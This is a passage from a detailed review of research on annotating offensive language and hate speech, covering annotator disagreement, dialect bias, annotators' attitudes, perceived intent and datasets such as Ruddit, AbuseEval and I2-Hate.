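| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" and supplying a short definition made no difference. Annotators seem to have relied on their own views anyway. Detailed guidelines produced high agreement even on these tweets, but a bad rule, such as one that classed every swear word as hateful, would probably also produce high agreement.

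Short definitions also do little to reduce differences in how people rate offensiveness. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and gave half of them a definition of the top rating. Differences between world regions were a little smaller among those given the definition, but still significant. The definition described rude or profane language used "in order to insult a targeted individual or group", so these raters had to consider the author's purpose and the target as well as their own reaction.

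When a rule has several parts, even a prescriptive label may not show which part the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each text. If a forum bans both swearing and insults to regions, that record would show whether an annotator objected to the swearing or the insult.

### Comparing comments

In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed annotators four Reddit comments at a time and asked them to choose the most offensive and the least offensive. This method, called best-worst scaling, does not require a boundary between offensive and inoffensive comments.

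Suppose the four are the insult to Martin, the compliment about the router, the question about the baby and the remark about reading the manual. If an annotator picks the insult as most offensive and the manual remark as least offensive, those two choices order five of the six possible pairs, all except the compliment and the baby question.

The dataset has 6,000 comments. Each appeared in eight sets of four, and six annotators judged each set, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The score is

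$$s = \frac{n_{\text{most}} - n_{\text{least}}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements, $n_{\text{most}}$ is how many picked the comment as most offensive, and $n_{\text{least}}$ is how many picked it as least offensive. A comment with 30 "most" and 6 "least" out of 48 scores 0.5. The scale runs from −1, for a comment that annotators always pick as least offensive, to 1, for one they always pick as most offensive.

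An annotator who has read fifty vile comments may stop noticing mild ones, but can still tell which of two is worse. The scores are also highly reproducible. Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and scored the comments from each half, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. This correlation measures how stable the crowd's average is, not how much individual annotators agree. If half the annotators hated a comment and the rest loved it, both random sets of judgements would give it a score near zero.

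Ruddit's scores are relative to the collection. If the researchers added a thousand threats, most of the other comments would get lower scores, although nobody's reaction to them had changed. A moderator could use the scores to decide which comments to read first, but they don't show at what point a comment becomes offensive. Hada and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different applications, and whoever sets a threshold needs other evidence for it.

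The low end of the scale is also ambiguous, because the instructions equated "least offensive" with "most supportive". A dull remark about headphones is no more offensive than a warm compliment, but it will probably score higher for offensiveness. Comparing comments also doesn't settle whose reaction counts. All the annotators lived in the United States, and Hada and colleagues say the scores represent what most of these annotators thought, not the "correct" values.

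### Dialect and racial bias

A crowd's average reaction can be unfair to speakers whose dialect the crowd doesn't know well. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets, collecting five ratings of each tweet under three conditions, with different workers in each. In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, they also saw the dialect a program had detected. In the race condition, they saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives their answers for the tweets in AAE.

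| Condition | "To you": yes | "To you": maybe | "To anyone": yes | "To anyone": maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

With yes counted as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0, the average for "anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both other conditions. The average for "you" fell significantly only in the race condition, from 0.33 to 0.25.

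The tweets were the same in every condition, so the ratings depended on more than their wording. But the workers in the dialect and race conditions received advice as well as information. Their instructions said that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in AAE. Some workers may have followed this advice, which would make their answers partly prescriptive. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise.

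The fall in the "anyone" ratings is odd if workers took the question literally, because some reader could still take offence at a tweet whose author is Black. Perhaps workers took "anyone" to mean a sensible reader who knows who wrote the tweet.

Sap and colleagues also examined the labels in two datasets whose annotators had no such information, the three-class collection by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and the larger one by Founta and colleagues. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the "offensive" label in the three-class data (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the larger dataset (0.35). The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the three-class data and 0.14 in the larger dataset. The 0.14 fell to about 0.05 without the tweets that contained one slur that members of the insulted group now use without hostility. Dialect was therefore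 associated mainly with the labels for general rudeness.

Classifiers trained on these datasets reproduced the association. The next table shows how often each classifier gave a label to test tweets that annotators had not given that label.

| Classifier's wrong label | Tweets in AAE | Tweets in white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (three-class data) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (Founta and colleagues' data) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

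At these rates, a platform that hid every tweet the three-class classifier labelled offensive would hide inoffensive tweets by AAE speakers about five times as often as those by speakers of white-aligned English. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on tweets in white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier usually did the same.

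Sap and colleagues then ran the three-class classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. Treating this difference as bias requires assuming that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, and the researchers state this assumption explicitly.

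Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same problem in all of them. The classifiers tended to predict abuse more often for text in AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on both 2019 papers as evidence of dialect bias.

### Annotators' beliefs

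Annotators' opinions about race, swearing and free speech can affect their labels, as can their knowledge of the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured these opinions in two studies. In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five were in AAE and five had swear words. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters of varied race and politics assigned to each post.

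The researchers used seven attitude scales. On the scale for racist beliefs, people rated, for instance, how much they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The next table shows how each attitude and political leaning correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts in the study of 641 people.

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Correlation with racism rating |
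|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in annotators' average offensiveness ratings. The attitudes overlap heavily, so their effects can't be added together. Race mattered less than the strongest of these attitudes. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

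Different attitudes correlated with ratings of swearing. Traditionalists found the posts with swear words more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believed in correct English (0.11). None of the attitudes was significantly related to how offensive people found the five AAE posts. But in the study with 571 posts, where some of the AAE posts also contained vulgar words, conservative and traditionalist annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive.

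Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic, but found no significant difference by race in either study. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite this line of research for the claim that non-Black annotators are more likely to do so. The study with 641 people doesn't support that claim, although it included only about 80 Black participants and so might have missed a small difference.

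In these studies, annotators also answered separate questions about offence "to you" and "to anyone". The answers had a correlation of 0.86, and the researchers averaged them into one offensiveness score. Two sets of answers can rise and fall together while one stays consistently higher, and averaging removes that gap. The score therefore can't show whether an annotator with racist beliefs was personally less offended by the anti-Black posts or thought that fewer other people would be.

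Nationality explains even less of the variation in offensiveness ratings than race does. In the study of 21 countries, Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher ratings. A dataset that recorded only its annotators' nationalities would miss most of the reasons they disagree.

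### Does disagreement make hate subjective?

Findings like these have encouraged researchers to treat all judgements of abuse, including racism and sexism, as subjective. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that this confuses hate with offence. They regard offence as an experience that only the person having it can report. Racism and sexism, however, rest on stereotypes that individuals hold but that come from their society. Researchers can catalogue a culture's stereotypes, and people can recognise one without believing it.

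Whether a remark relies on a stereotype is therefore a matter of fact that depends on when and where somebody makes it. On this account, the compliment about the router is sexist even if it delights the woman who fixed the router and charms every annotator. Annotators may all recognise the stereotype and differ only in how much it bothers them, so their disagreement about offence is no evidence that sexism is a matter of opinion.

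Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend separate labels for the two concepts. For racism or sexism, they would ask annotators whether a text refers to stereotypes about a particular group. They would also recruit subject experts, or people with experience of the prejudice, and let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge.

The opposing view, that every annotator's reading is valid, is hard to dispute for offence. One post in *Annotators with Attitudes* expresses a dislike of Black doctors and calls it just a preference. An annotator who says this post doesn't offend them is probably telling the truth. But if every judgement of whether the post is racist is equally valid, people with strongly racist beliefs get an equal say in what counts as racism, which Cercas Curry and colleagues are right to resist.

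Asking annotators about racism doesn't remove the influence of their own attitudes. In the table above, racist beliefs correlate more strongly with the racism ratings than with the offensiveness ratings. Cercas Curry and colleagues could reasonably reply that annotators with racist beliefs lack competence, or that they don't want to call a view they share racist. They could also reasonably add that the question began "In your opinion", which invites a personal answer. But if offence, incompetence or reluctance can explain every disagreement about racism, no set of labels could count against the theory, unless there is an independent way to tell who is competent.

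They write that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance, or even to know what characteristics such people would need. They add that belonging to the targeted group is not necessarily enough.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) shows that group membership may have little effect on how raters label comments. African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither labelled the same 25,500 comments, with five raters from each pool per comment. LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to label comments toxic. African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, but were slightly more likely to label comments as identity attacks and slightly less likely to label them as insults.

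For 12.4% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the two averages matched. But the researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments in the collection because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, so 71% is only a little higher than one would expect. Choosing raters by identity changes some labels, but it doesn't show which pool's label is correct.

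Detailed guidelines are a more promising way to apply a shared standard. The annotators who used them in the experiment with 200 tweets reached a kappa of 0.78, although their personal reactions presumably differed as much as those of the other groups. But researchers wrote that standard, and agreement among the annotators who used it doesn't prove that it matches a society's norms. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe those norms as fuzzy at the border, where many disputed posts fall.

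Their stereotype question would also need additions. Counterspeech often mentions a stereotype to reject it, so an annotator could truthfully answer yes for a post that condemns sexism. The polite proposal to keep immigrants out of a club states no stereotype, so a literal-minded annotator would answer no.

Their narrower conclusion holds despite these objections. Disagreement about offence can't show that hate is subjective, because offensiveness and hate are different things. It also can't settle whether borderline cases of hate have a definite answer.

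### Reactions in replies

The person who received a message may have reacted quite differently from the annotators who label it. In *Leveraging Conflicts in Social Media Posts*, Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of the recipient's reaction by searching Twitter for posts such as "Didn't mean to offend you" and working backwards through the conversation. In one example, a user remarked that losing weight helps with knee pain. The other user objected that this person knew nothing about them, and the first replied that they hadn't meant to offend. The remark about weight went into the dataset.

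After filtering, the researchers had 4,027 conversations, most of them four posts long. At least three crowd workers rated the offensiveness of each of 2,401 remarks from 0 to 100, imagining themselves as the recipient. Only 54% met the researchers' standard for an offensive remark, which required an average rating of at least 50 and enough confidence from the raters. In the other cases, the recipient may not have been offended, or may have been offended for reasons that strangers couldn't see.

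This method finds offence that keyword searches miss, but it doesn't record the recipient's reaction directly. The disclaimer shows that the author thought the other person was offended, and the score comes from strangers imagining how they would have felt. The search also misses recipients who said nothing and authors who didn't notice or care.

Workers rated 200 remarks alone and then within their conversations. After seeing the conversation, they raised their offensiveness ratings for mild-sounding remarks more often than they lowered them. A label for an isolated post may therefore understate how offended the recipient felt.

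Classifiers trained on older datasets missed most of these remarks. One trained on OLID found 26% of them and one trained on Founta and colleagues' data found 14%. Training on the new remarks raised the share found to between 64% and 83%. However, all the offensive posts in the test came from the new collection and all the inoffensive ones came from Founta and colleagues' data, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise which collection a post came from.

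### Personal filters and findings of hate

An offensiveness label is well suited to a personal filter, which hides posts from only one user. The best labels are that user's own answers to the "you" question. If these are scarce, ratings from people who react similarly may help, provided that the dataset keeps individual ratings, because a majority label discards the differences between people. Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 of their individual annotations, and Hada and colleagues released their annotators' separate choices along with the scores.

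A user of such a filter might hide the insult to Martin, the complaint about the printer and her cousin's opinions on tax. She doesn't have to justify these choices, because nobody else loses access to the posts. Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly say that separating offence from hate lets individuals decide what they want to see.

A moderator who removes a post as hate speech needs a different kind of label, because that decision affects every reader as well as the author and involves a claim about whom the post attacks. The insult to Martin would not become hate speech even if a thousand annotators found it offensive, and the proposal to keep immigrants out of the club could still be hate speech if none of them did.

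## Intent: what annotators can infer about an author

Annotators who are asked about intent must infer a stranger's purpose from a few words. They can't check their answers, and they may be influenced by how hurtful they find the words.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference in experiments that vary what a person meant, how much harm they did, or both. The results help show whether annotators will answer two separate questions about a message independently.

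### How intent changes the harm people see

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had different participants read about the same harm and varied only whether someone had caused it on purpose. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost the employees part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that he had made it deliberately so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The loss was the same, but participants who read that it was deliberate thought it did more damage to the employees and their families.

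Ratings of damage have no correct answer, so Ames and Fiske also used a task that had one. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, watched a series of costs flash on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and then estimated the total. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage were accurate to within about $100, while those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated by about $2,200. The bias persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate.

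Ames and Fiske also gave participants one space for the sum of the damage and another for punitive damages. Participants could have expressed their anger in the second space and just added up the costs in the first, but they still overestimated the sum when they believed the harm was intentional.

Asking annotators about intent separately may therefore not keep malice out of their offensiveness ratings. The comparison with the crops is inexact, because their cost was fixed, whereas malice can make a remark hurt more. If an insult from an enemy upsets Martin more than the same words from a clumsy friend, annotators are not mistaken to rate the enemy's version as more offensive.

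In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske attribute the overestimates to a wish to blame the culprit, which leads people to exaggerate the harm to build a case. This wish accounted for the whole effect in their analysis. Researchers had usually inferred such a wish from ratings of blameworthiness, so Ames and Fiske adapted methods from animal research to assess it more directly.

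Legal training does not remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated the harm done by various actions from 1 to 9. All three groups rated the intentional actions as more harmful than the accidental ones, although both sets covered an equivalent range of harm. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harms lower than the comparison group did and intentional harms about the same. The study used harmful actions rather than rude posts, but the result is a reason to doubt that expert annotators would separate harm from intent better than crowd workers do.

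### How people judge a speaker's intent

Harm can also affect how people judge the person who caused it. In *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination*, Swim, Scott and colleagues (2003) report four experiments on how people use information about an actor's intent and the harm to a target. Participants were more likely to call the actor prejudiced, and the behaviour discriminatory, when intent was present. When they were unsure about intent, they relied on harm. Greater harm made the behaviour seem more discriminatory, which in turn made the actor seem more prejudiced.

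Annotators are nearly always unsure about intent. If they reason as these participants did, they will sometimes label a post "intended" partly because they find it very hurtful. This, together with the results of Ames and Fiske, may be another reason why workers on Social Bias Frames gave positive answers to the offensiveness and intent questions at almost the same rate.

Swim and colleagues also found that harm had a stronger influence on targets than on observers. Annotators are usually observers, so they may be less ready than a message's recipient to infer prejudice from the hurt it caused. Participants were more cautious about judging the actor than the behaviour, so annotators may call a post offensive more readily than they accuse its author of malice.

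People can still judge offence separately from intent to offend, at least when they know the situation. In *Ambiguity Under Scrutiny*, Korman, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 457 people each read one short story in which a speaker makes a remark based on a false belief. Participants then rated, in random order and on a scale from 0 to 6, how offended the hearer was, how far the speaker intended to offend, and how much blame the speaker deserved.

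The researchers wrote six stories, each in three versions. In one story, a surgeon called Samantha enters a patient's room in a white coat, and the patient asks, "When will the doctor be here?" In the second version, she has come straight from a run in sweaty exercise clothes, so the patient has an innocent reason for the mistake. In the third, the doctor is a man. The other five stories varied in the same way, and most were about race or ethnicity.

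| Version | Offence | Intent to offend | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark to a member of a minority or disadvantaged group | 4.36 | 2.79 | 4.51 |
| Same remark and hearer, with an innocent explanation available | 3.42 | 2.01 | 3.05 |
| Same remark to someone outside that group | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.97 |

Participants rated offence well above intent in every version. In the two versions with an innocent explanation, they thought the hearer from the minority or disadvantaged group was more offended, but the small difference in their ratings of intent was not statistically significant. If people were basing both ratings on a single general impression, both would probably have changed.

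The results also show how much a remark's meaning depends on its situation. An annotator who saw only the question "When will the doctor be here?" would have no reason to suspect offence or malice. When the story supplied an innocent explanation, the average intent rating fell by 0.78 and the average offence rating by 0.94.

Participants disagreed more about intent than about offence. In the version without an innocent explanation, the standard deviation was 1.93 for intent and 1.41 for offence. The average intent rating was 2.79, just below the middle of the scale, but with such a large spread, many participants must have given ratings well above or below it. A majority vote on intent would hide this disagreement.

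Participants also blamed the speaker in the first version heavily, although on average they leaned towards thinking the offence unintentional. In a second experiment, Korman and colleagues found similar judgements whether or not a story revealed the speaker's prejudice or ignorance. They suggest that people suspect a lasting prejudice behind the mistake and blame the speaker for that prejudice. An annotator may likewise suspect prejudice in the man who complimented a woman on fixing the router. If the scheme has a question about intent but none about prejudice, the annotator might answer "yes, probably" to avoid seeming to excuse him.

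People also differ in how much they think intent matters. *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms* (Yonas, 2025) describes five studies in which Black and White participants read about harms between and within racial groups. In one example, a White person refuses to sit next to a Black person. In another, a White person refuses to sit next to someone who is also White. In three of the studies, White participants gave more weight than Black participants to the wrongdoer's intent in harms between groups. They also punished these harms less in most of the studies. Neither difference appeared for harms within a group.

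Two annotators could agree that an author meant no harm and still disagree about whether the post is hateful. If the scheme's only label is "hateful" and its definition mentions intent, a researcher can't distinguish this disagreement from one about what the author meant. A separate question about intent would show that the annotators agree about the author.

### The evidence annotators have

The participants in these experiments read a story with a setting and sometimes a stated motive, whereas annotators often get one line of text. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers published between 2016 and 2024 that introduced datasets of online abuse, and recorded whether the annotation guidelines mentioned intent, whether annotators had any context, and whether they had to identify the target.

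| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines mention intent | 20 | 47.6% |
| Annotators get context | 15 | 35.7% |
| Annotators identify the target | 14 | 33.3% |
| All of these | 3 | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues' count of 20 datasets includes any that mention intent in their instructions or definitions. Fewer than 20 must have a separate intent label, because one of those counted is the three-class dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, whose workers saw isolated tweets and answered no separate question about intent.

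Only 15 papers gave annotators context, so at least five of the 20 that mention intent gave none. The true number is higher because some of the 15 don't mention intent. One of these presents a collection of Fox News comments. Its annotators saw the conversation around each comment but had no instruction about what the commenter meant.

Context also covers very different kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues include the surrounding conversation, the author's profile or location, and any image attached to the post. The message before "You daft old goat, you've beaten me again!" could show that two friends were playing chess. The author's location would reveal almost nothing about whether he meant to insult anyone, and might lead an annotator to guess from a stereotype.

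Profile information can change labels without making them more accurate. In the dialect experiment described earlier, workers gave lower offensiveness ratings when they had the author's likely race and advice on how to use it. Researchers who show annotators profiles to help them judge intent should also collect some labels without profiles, to measure how much the profiles changed the labels.

Research on classifiers has also made little use of context. Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on detecting abuse, published between 2013 and early 2024. Only 16 used information about the user, and only 10 used information about the post beyond its text. Three papers combined six of the ten kinds of evidence that Wang and colleagues looked for, and none used more. To illustrate the problem, Wang and colleagues give a sentence in which the speaker promises to kill someone for leaving the dishes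 again. The classifier ToxicBERT labels it as toxic and threatening. A human reader would probably take the speaker for an exasperated housemate, but would be less sure if the two people had a history of violence.

### AbuseEval: a definition with a purpose in it

Caselli and colleagues tried to build intent into the definition of abuse instead of asking annotators about it directly. They relabelled OLID, a dataset of tweets labelled for offensiveness and then for target, to create AbuseEval. They were concerned that OLID's offensive label depended too much on vocabulary. By their count, 2,901 of the 4,400 offensive tweets in its training data contained a profanity or slur.

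They define language as abusive if it is hurtful and the speaker's purpose is to insult or offend another person or group for their personal qualities, opinions, actions and the like. Annotators labelled each tweet as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive.

The annotators had no separate question about the author's purpose. They followed a decision tree, and several of its rules concern the text rather than the author:

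- A tweet that is not an intelligible utterance counts as abusive only if its hashtags are abusive. Caselli and colleagues give the example of a tweet that breaks off after "you" and a swear word, and point out that the missing word might have been "genius" or "idiot".
- Abusive words inside a quotation do not make a tweet abusive unless something else shows that its author agrees with them.
- Swearing without a target does not count.
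- If a tweet can't be understood without more context, and the annotator can't find that context, it is not abusive. In one such tweet, the author misses somebody and addresses them with a word that is often an insult to women.

Explicit abuse is visible in the wording, such as an insulting noun or the command to go to hell. An example would be "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse." Implicit abuse depends on devices such as sarcasm and rhetorical questions, as in "Martin, have you considered charging people to make you stop?"

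Under these rules, 1,651 of OLID's 4,400 offensive training tweets, or 37.5%, were not abusive.

| AbuseEval label | Targeted, according to OLID | Untargeted, according to OLID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly abusive | 1,887 | 136 | 2,023 |
| Implicitly abusive | 668 | 58 | 726 |
| Not abusive | 1,321 | 330 | 1,651 |

The 37.5% of offensive tweets that lost their label could have lost it because the author meant no harm, or because the tweet quoted someone, had no target or was impossible to interpret. The rule about targets cannot account for most of the change, since OLID's annotators had found a target in 1,321 of these 1,651 tweets. Researchers cannot tell from the new labels which rule applied to each tweet, so they cannot treat 37.5% as the share that was unintentional. If the annotators had recorded the rule behind each decision, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* recommends, a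 researcher could count the tweets that lost their label because the author meant no harm.

The 194 tweets in the opposite corner of the table are also puzzling. AbuseEval labels them abusive and OLID labels them untargeted, but Caselli and colleagues say that abuse, as they define it, is always targeted. OLID's crowd workers may have missed some targets, or the AbuseEval annotators may have applied the definition loosely.

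None of the 8,840 training tweets that OLID labelled inoffensive is labelled abusive in AbuseEval. Caselli and colleagues describe their work as refining OLID's offensive labels, so in effect only tweets that OLID labelled offensive could be labelled abusive. AbuseEval can therefore record that an offensive message lacked intent, but it cannot identify messages whose authors tried to offend and failed. It would miss the sneer about reading the manual, however clearly its author had meant it as an insult.

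Three of the researchers labelled the same 100 training tweets. All three agreed on 63 of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 88 tweets, while the third agreed with one of them on only 67 and with the other on 70.

After discussing their disagreements, they labelled the same tweets again and reached a kappa of 0.86. This shows that the three colleagues could settle their differences, but not that a new annotator with the same guidelines would make the same choices about new tweets.

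Some disagreements were about words such as "weirdo", which one person may find insulting and another mild. Others were about irony, or the line between a negative opinion and veiled abuse. In one sarcastic tweet, the author said that gun control should consist of guarding one's firearms from thieves and children. Two annotators labelled it not abusive and one labelled it implicitly abusive. After discussion, the tweet was labelled implicitly abusive. It could be a joke about a policy or a jab at the people who support it, and annotators can't tell from the wording which the author meant.

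Caselli and colleagues then tested whether the new labels help a classifier recognise hate speech. They trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on OLID's offensive labels and on AbuseEval's abusive labels. They took the test data from HatEval, a separate collection of tweets for detecting hate against immigrants and women, and also trained a classifier on HatEval's own training data.

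| Training labels | Precision on hate | Recall on hate | Recall on other tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID: offensive | 0.462 | 0.712 | 0.402 | 0.528 |
| AbuseEval: abusive | 0.531 | 0.510 | 0.672 | 0.591 |
| HatEval: hate speech | 0.479 | 0.950 | 0.254 | 0.514 |

Macro F1 rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with the AbuseEval labels, but the classifier detected less hate speech. The published figures imply that about 42% of test tweets are hateful. In a batch of 1,000, the classifier trained on OLID would find about 299 of the 420 hateful tweets and wrongly flag 347 others. The one trained on AbuseEval would find about 214 and wrongly flag 190. By these figures, F1 for the hate class falls from about 0.56 to 0.52, and the whole improvement in macro F1 comes from better recognition of tweets that are not hateful.

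Caselli and colleagues labelled no tweet abusive that OLID had not already labelled offensive, so it is hard to accept their conclusion that their labels capture abuse, including hate speech, that is missing from OLID. The new labels seem to help by removing harmless examples, so that the classifier raises fewer false alarms.

That explanation also needs testing, because AbuseEval has 1,651 fewer positive examples than OLID, and a classifier trained on fewer positives will usually flag fewer tweets. Relabelling 1,651 randomly chosen offensive tweets in OLID as negative, and training on the result, would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer positives. If a classifier trained on AbuseEval still did better, the remaining gain would reflect the dataset's rules about targets, quotations and missing context as well as its reference to purpose.

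There is better evidence that the new labels depend less on vocabulary. A program that only looked for any of 861 offensive terms reached a macro F1 of 0.722 on OLID's labels and 0.657 on AbuseEval's. But when BERT had to distinguish explicit from implicit abuse, it found 51% of the explicit tweets and only about 10% of the implicit ones, or roughly seven of the 72 in the test data.

### I2-Hate: seven hostile motives

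*When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026) uses a more detailed scheme to label why an author wrote a hateful post. It introduces I2-Hate, a dataset of 3,296 hateful posts from Twitter (now X). Annotators could assign each post one or more of seven intents and one or more of eight possible impacts.

| Intent label | Posts | Clues in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic incitement | 753 | Coded language, conspiracy theories, attempts to mobilise people |
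| Ideological expression | 717 | Hateful beliefs stated as facts |
| Dominance and subjugation | 520 | Degrading language that treats the target as inferior |
| Threat and intimidation | 445 | Open or veiled threats |
| Affective aggression | 441 | Rage, swearing and direct insults |
| Performative reinforcement | 424 | In-group jokes, jargon and memes |
| Derisive trolling | 383 | Bad-faith questions and provocation |

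The impacts include psychological harm, dehumanization, incitement to violence and the normalization of prejudice. They are broader than offensiveness because they concern what a post might do to people or to society. For example, a calm post full of false statistics could normalize prejudice without upsetting the annotator.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for impact, which is high for judgements of this kind. However, the paper is inconsistent about who the annotators were and how many posts they labelled. Its appendix describes them as three undergraduate computer science students, while its ethics statement describes three mental health professionals. It gives the dataset size as 3,296 but says that each annotator labelled "all 2,408 posts". These discrepancies make the agreement figures harder to interpret.

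The guidelines may also explain the high agreement on intent. The clues for affective aggression include profanity, slurs and direct insults, and those for derisive trolling include "just asking questions". Annotators can recognise these in the text without working out what the author wanted. The common word pairs in each category fit this explanation. "Blood boil" and "shaking rage" are typical of affective aggression, "just asking" of trolling, and "day reckoning" of threats.

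Annotators also had long posts to read, with median lengths ranging from 121 to 142 words across the seven intents. A 140-word post on why a group is ruining the country gives much more evidence of its author's motive than a comment like "Amazing, for a woman!"

Some of the intents and impacts overlap by definition, so their labels partly record the same features twice. Trolling "may also serve to disrupt conversations", according to the guidelines, and disruption of public discourse is one of the impacts. Annotators assigned that impact to 317 of the 383 trolling posts. They also labelled 370 of the 445 threatening posts as incitement to violence. Misinformation is one of the listed clues for strategic incitement, and annotators linked 506 of the 753 posts with that intent to misinformation.

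Singhal and Joshi trained 19 language models of moderate size on the labels. The best macro F1 was 0.903 for intent, from DeBERTa-v3-base, and 0.825 for impact, from BART-large. On average the models scored 0.882 for intent and 0.788 for impact. The intent task may be easier because posts have fewer intent labels than impact labels (an average of 1.1 versus 1.8) and because some intents have distinctive stock phrases, so the higher scores may not mean that motives are easier to detect than consequences.

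They also tested four general-purpose language models from 2025, which received the definitions and at most three examples instead of training on the dataset. The text of the paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best of these, with a macro F1 of 0.624 for intent and 0.582 for impact. In the paper's results table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on impact, but ChatGPT-5 did better on intent, scoring 0.639 with no examples.

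All four models gave posts many more labels than the annotators had. Singhal and Joshi take the gap between these models and the trained ones as evidence that the task requires subtle distinctions that a model has to learn from many examples. Another possibility is that the written definitions do not determine the labels. If three annotators develop shared habits during two weeks of training, a model can learn those habits from 2,000 labelled posts but not from the definitions. The trained models' high scores would then show that the annotators were consistent, but not that they were right about the posts' authors.

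I2-Hate's main limitation for studying intent is that it contains only hateful posts. Its annotators collected posts that met a definition of hate speech, and all seven intents they could choose from are hostile. Singhal and Joshi want moderators to be able to tell malicious threats from "ignorant microaggressions", but none of the intent labels describes ignorance or clumsiness. An annotator could not use them to record that the man who admired the router repair meant to be kind. The dataset can therefore show whether annotators distinguish a troll from an ideologue, but not whether they distinguish intended from unintended offence.

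### Can readers infer intent from a short post?

Wang and colleagues argue that even human readers struggle to understand an author's intent, and that current classifiers cannot reliably infer it from short text. The argument is strongest for messages such as the compliment about the router, which could be kind, condescending or sarcastic. It is weaker for the attack on pensioners, whose author hopes that they will read it.

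One option is to label perceived intent and call it that. Such a label can be accurate even if the annotator is wrong about the author, because it records how the message comes across. If nine in ten readers think a draft post is malicious, its author may want to know that before posting it, whatever they intended. The same label is much weaker evidence for punishing the author, since those readers could all be wrong about the intent.

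An intent label also needs a rule for cases where annotators can't tell. Social Bias Frames makes unsure workers lean towards yes or no, and AbuseEval puts uninterpretable tweets in the same class as harmless ones. AbuseEval's rule protects authors whose tweets make sense to their friends but not to annotators, which is sensible for a filter that deletes posts. But researchers can't use either dataset to measure how often intent is unclear.

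People outside the laboratory routinely infer intentions from evidence. Wang and colleagues give the example of a signature, which the law treats as outward evidence that a person intends to enter into a contract. Similarly, an annotator could treat a threat, or a stated wish to upset someone, as evidence of intent to offend. Most posts contain nothing as clear as a signature, so annotators using this approach would label many of them "can't tell".

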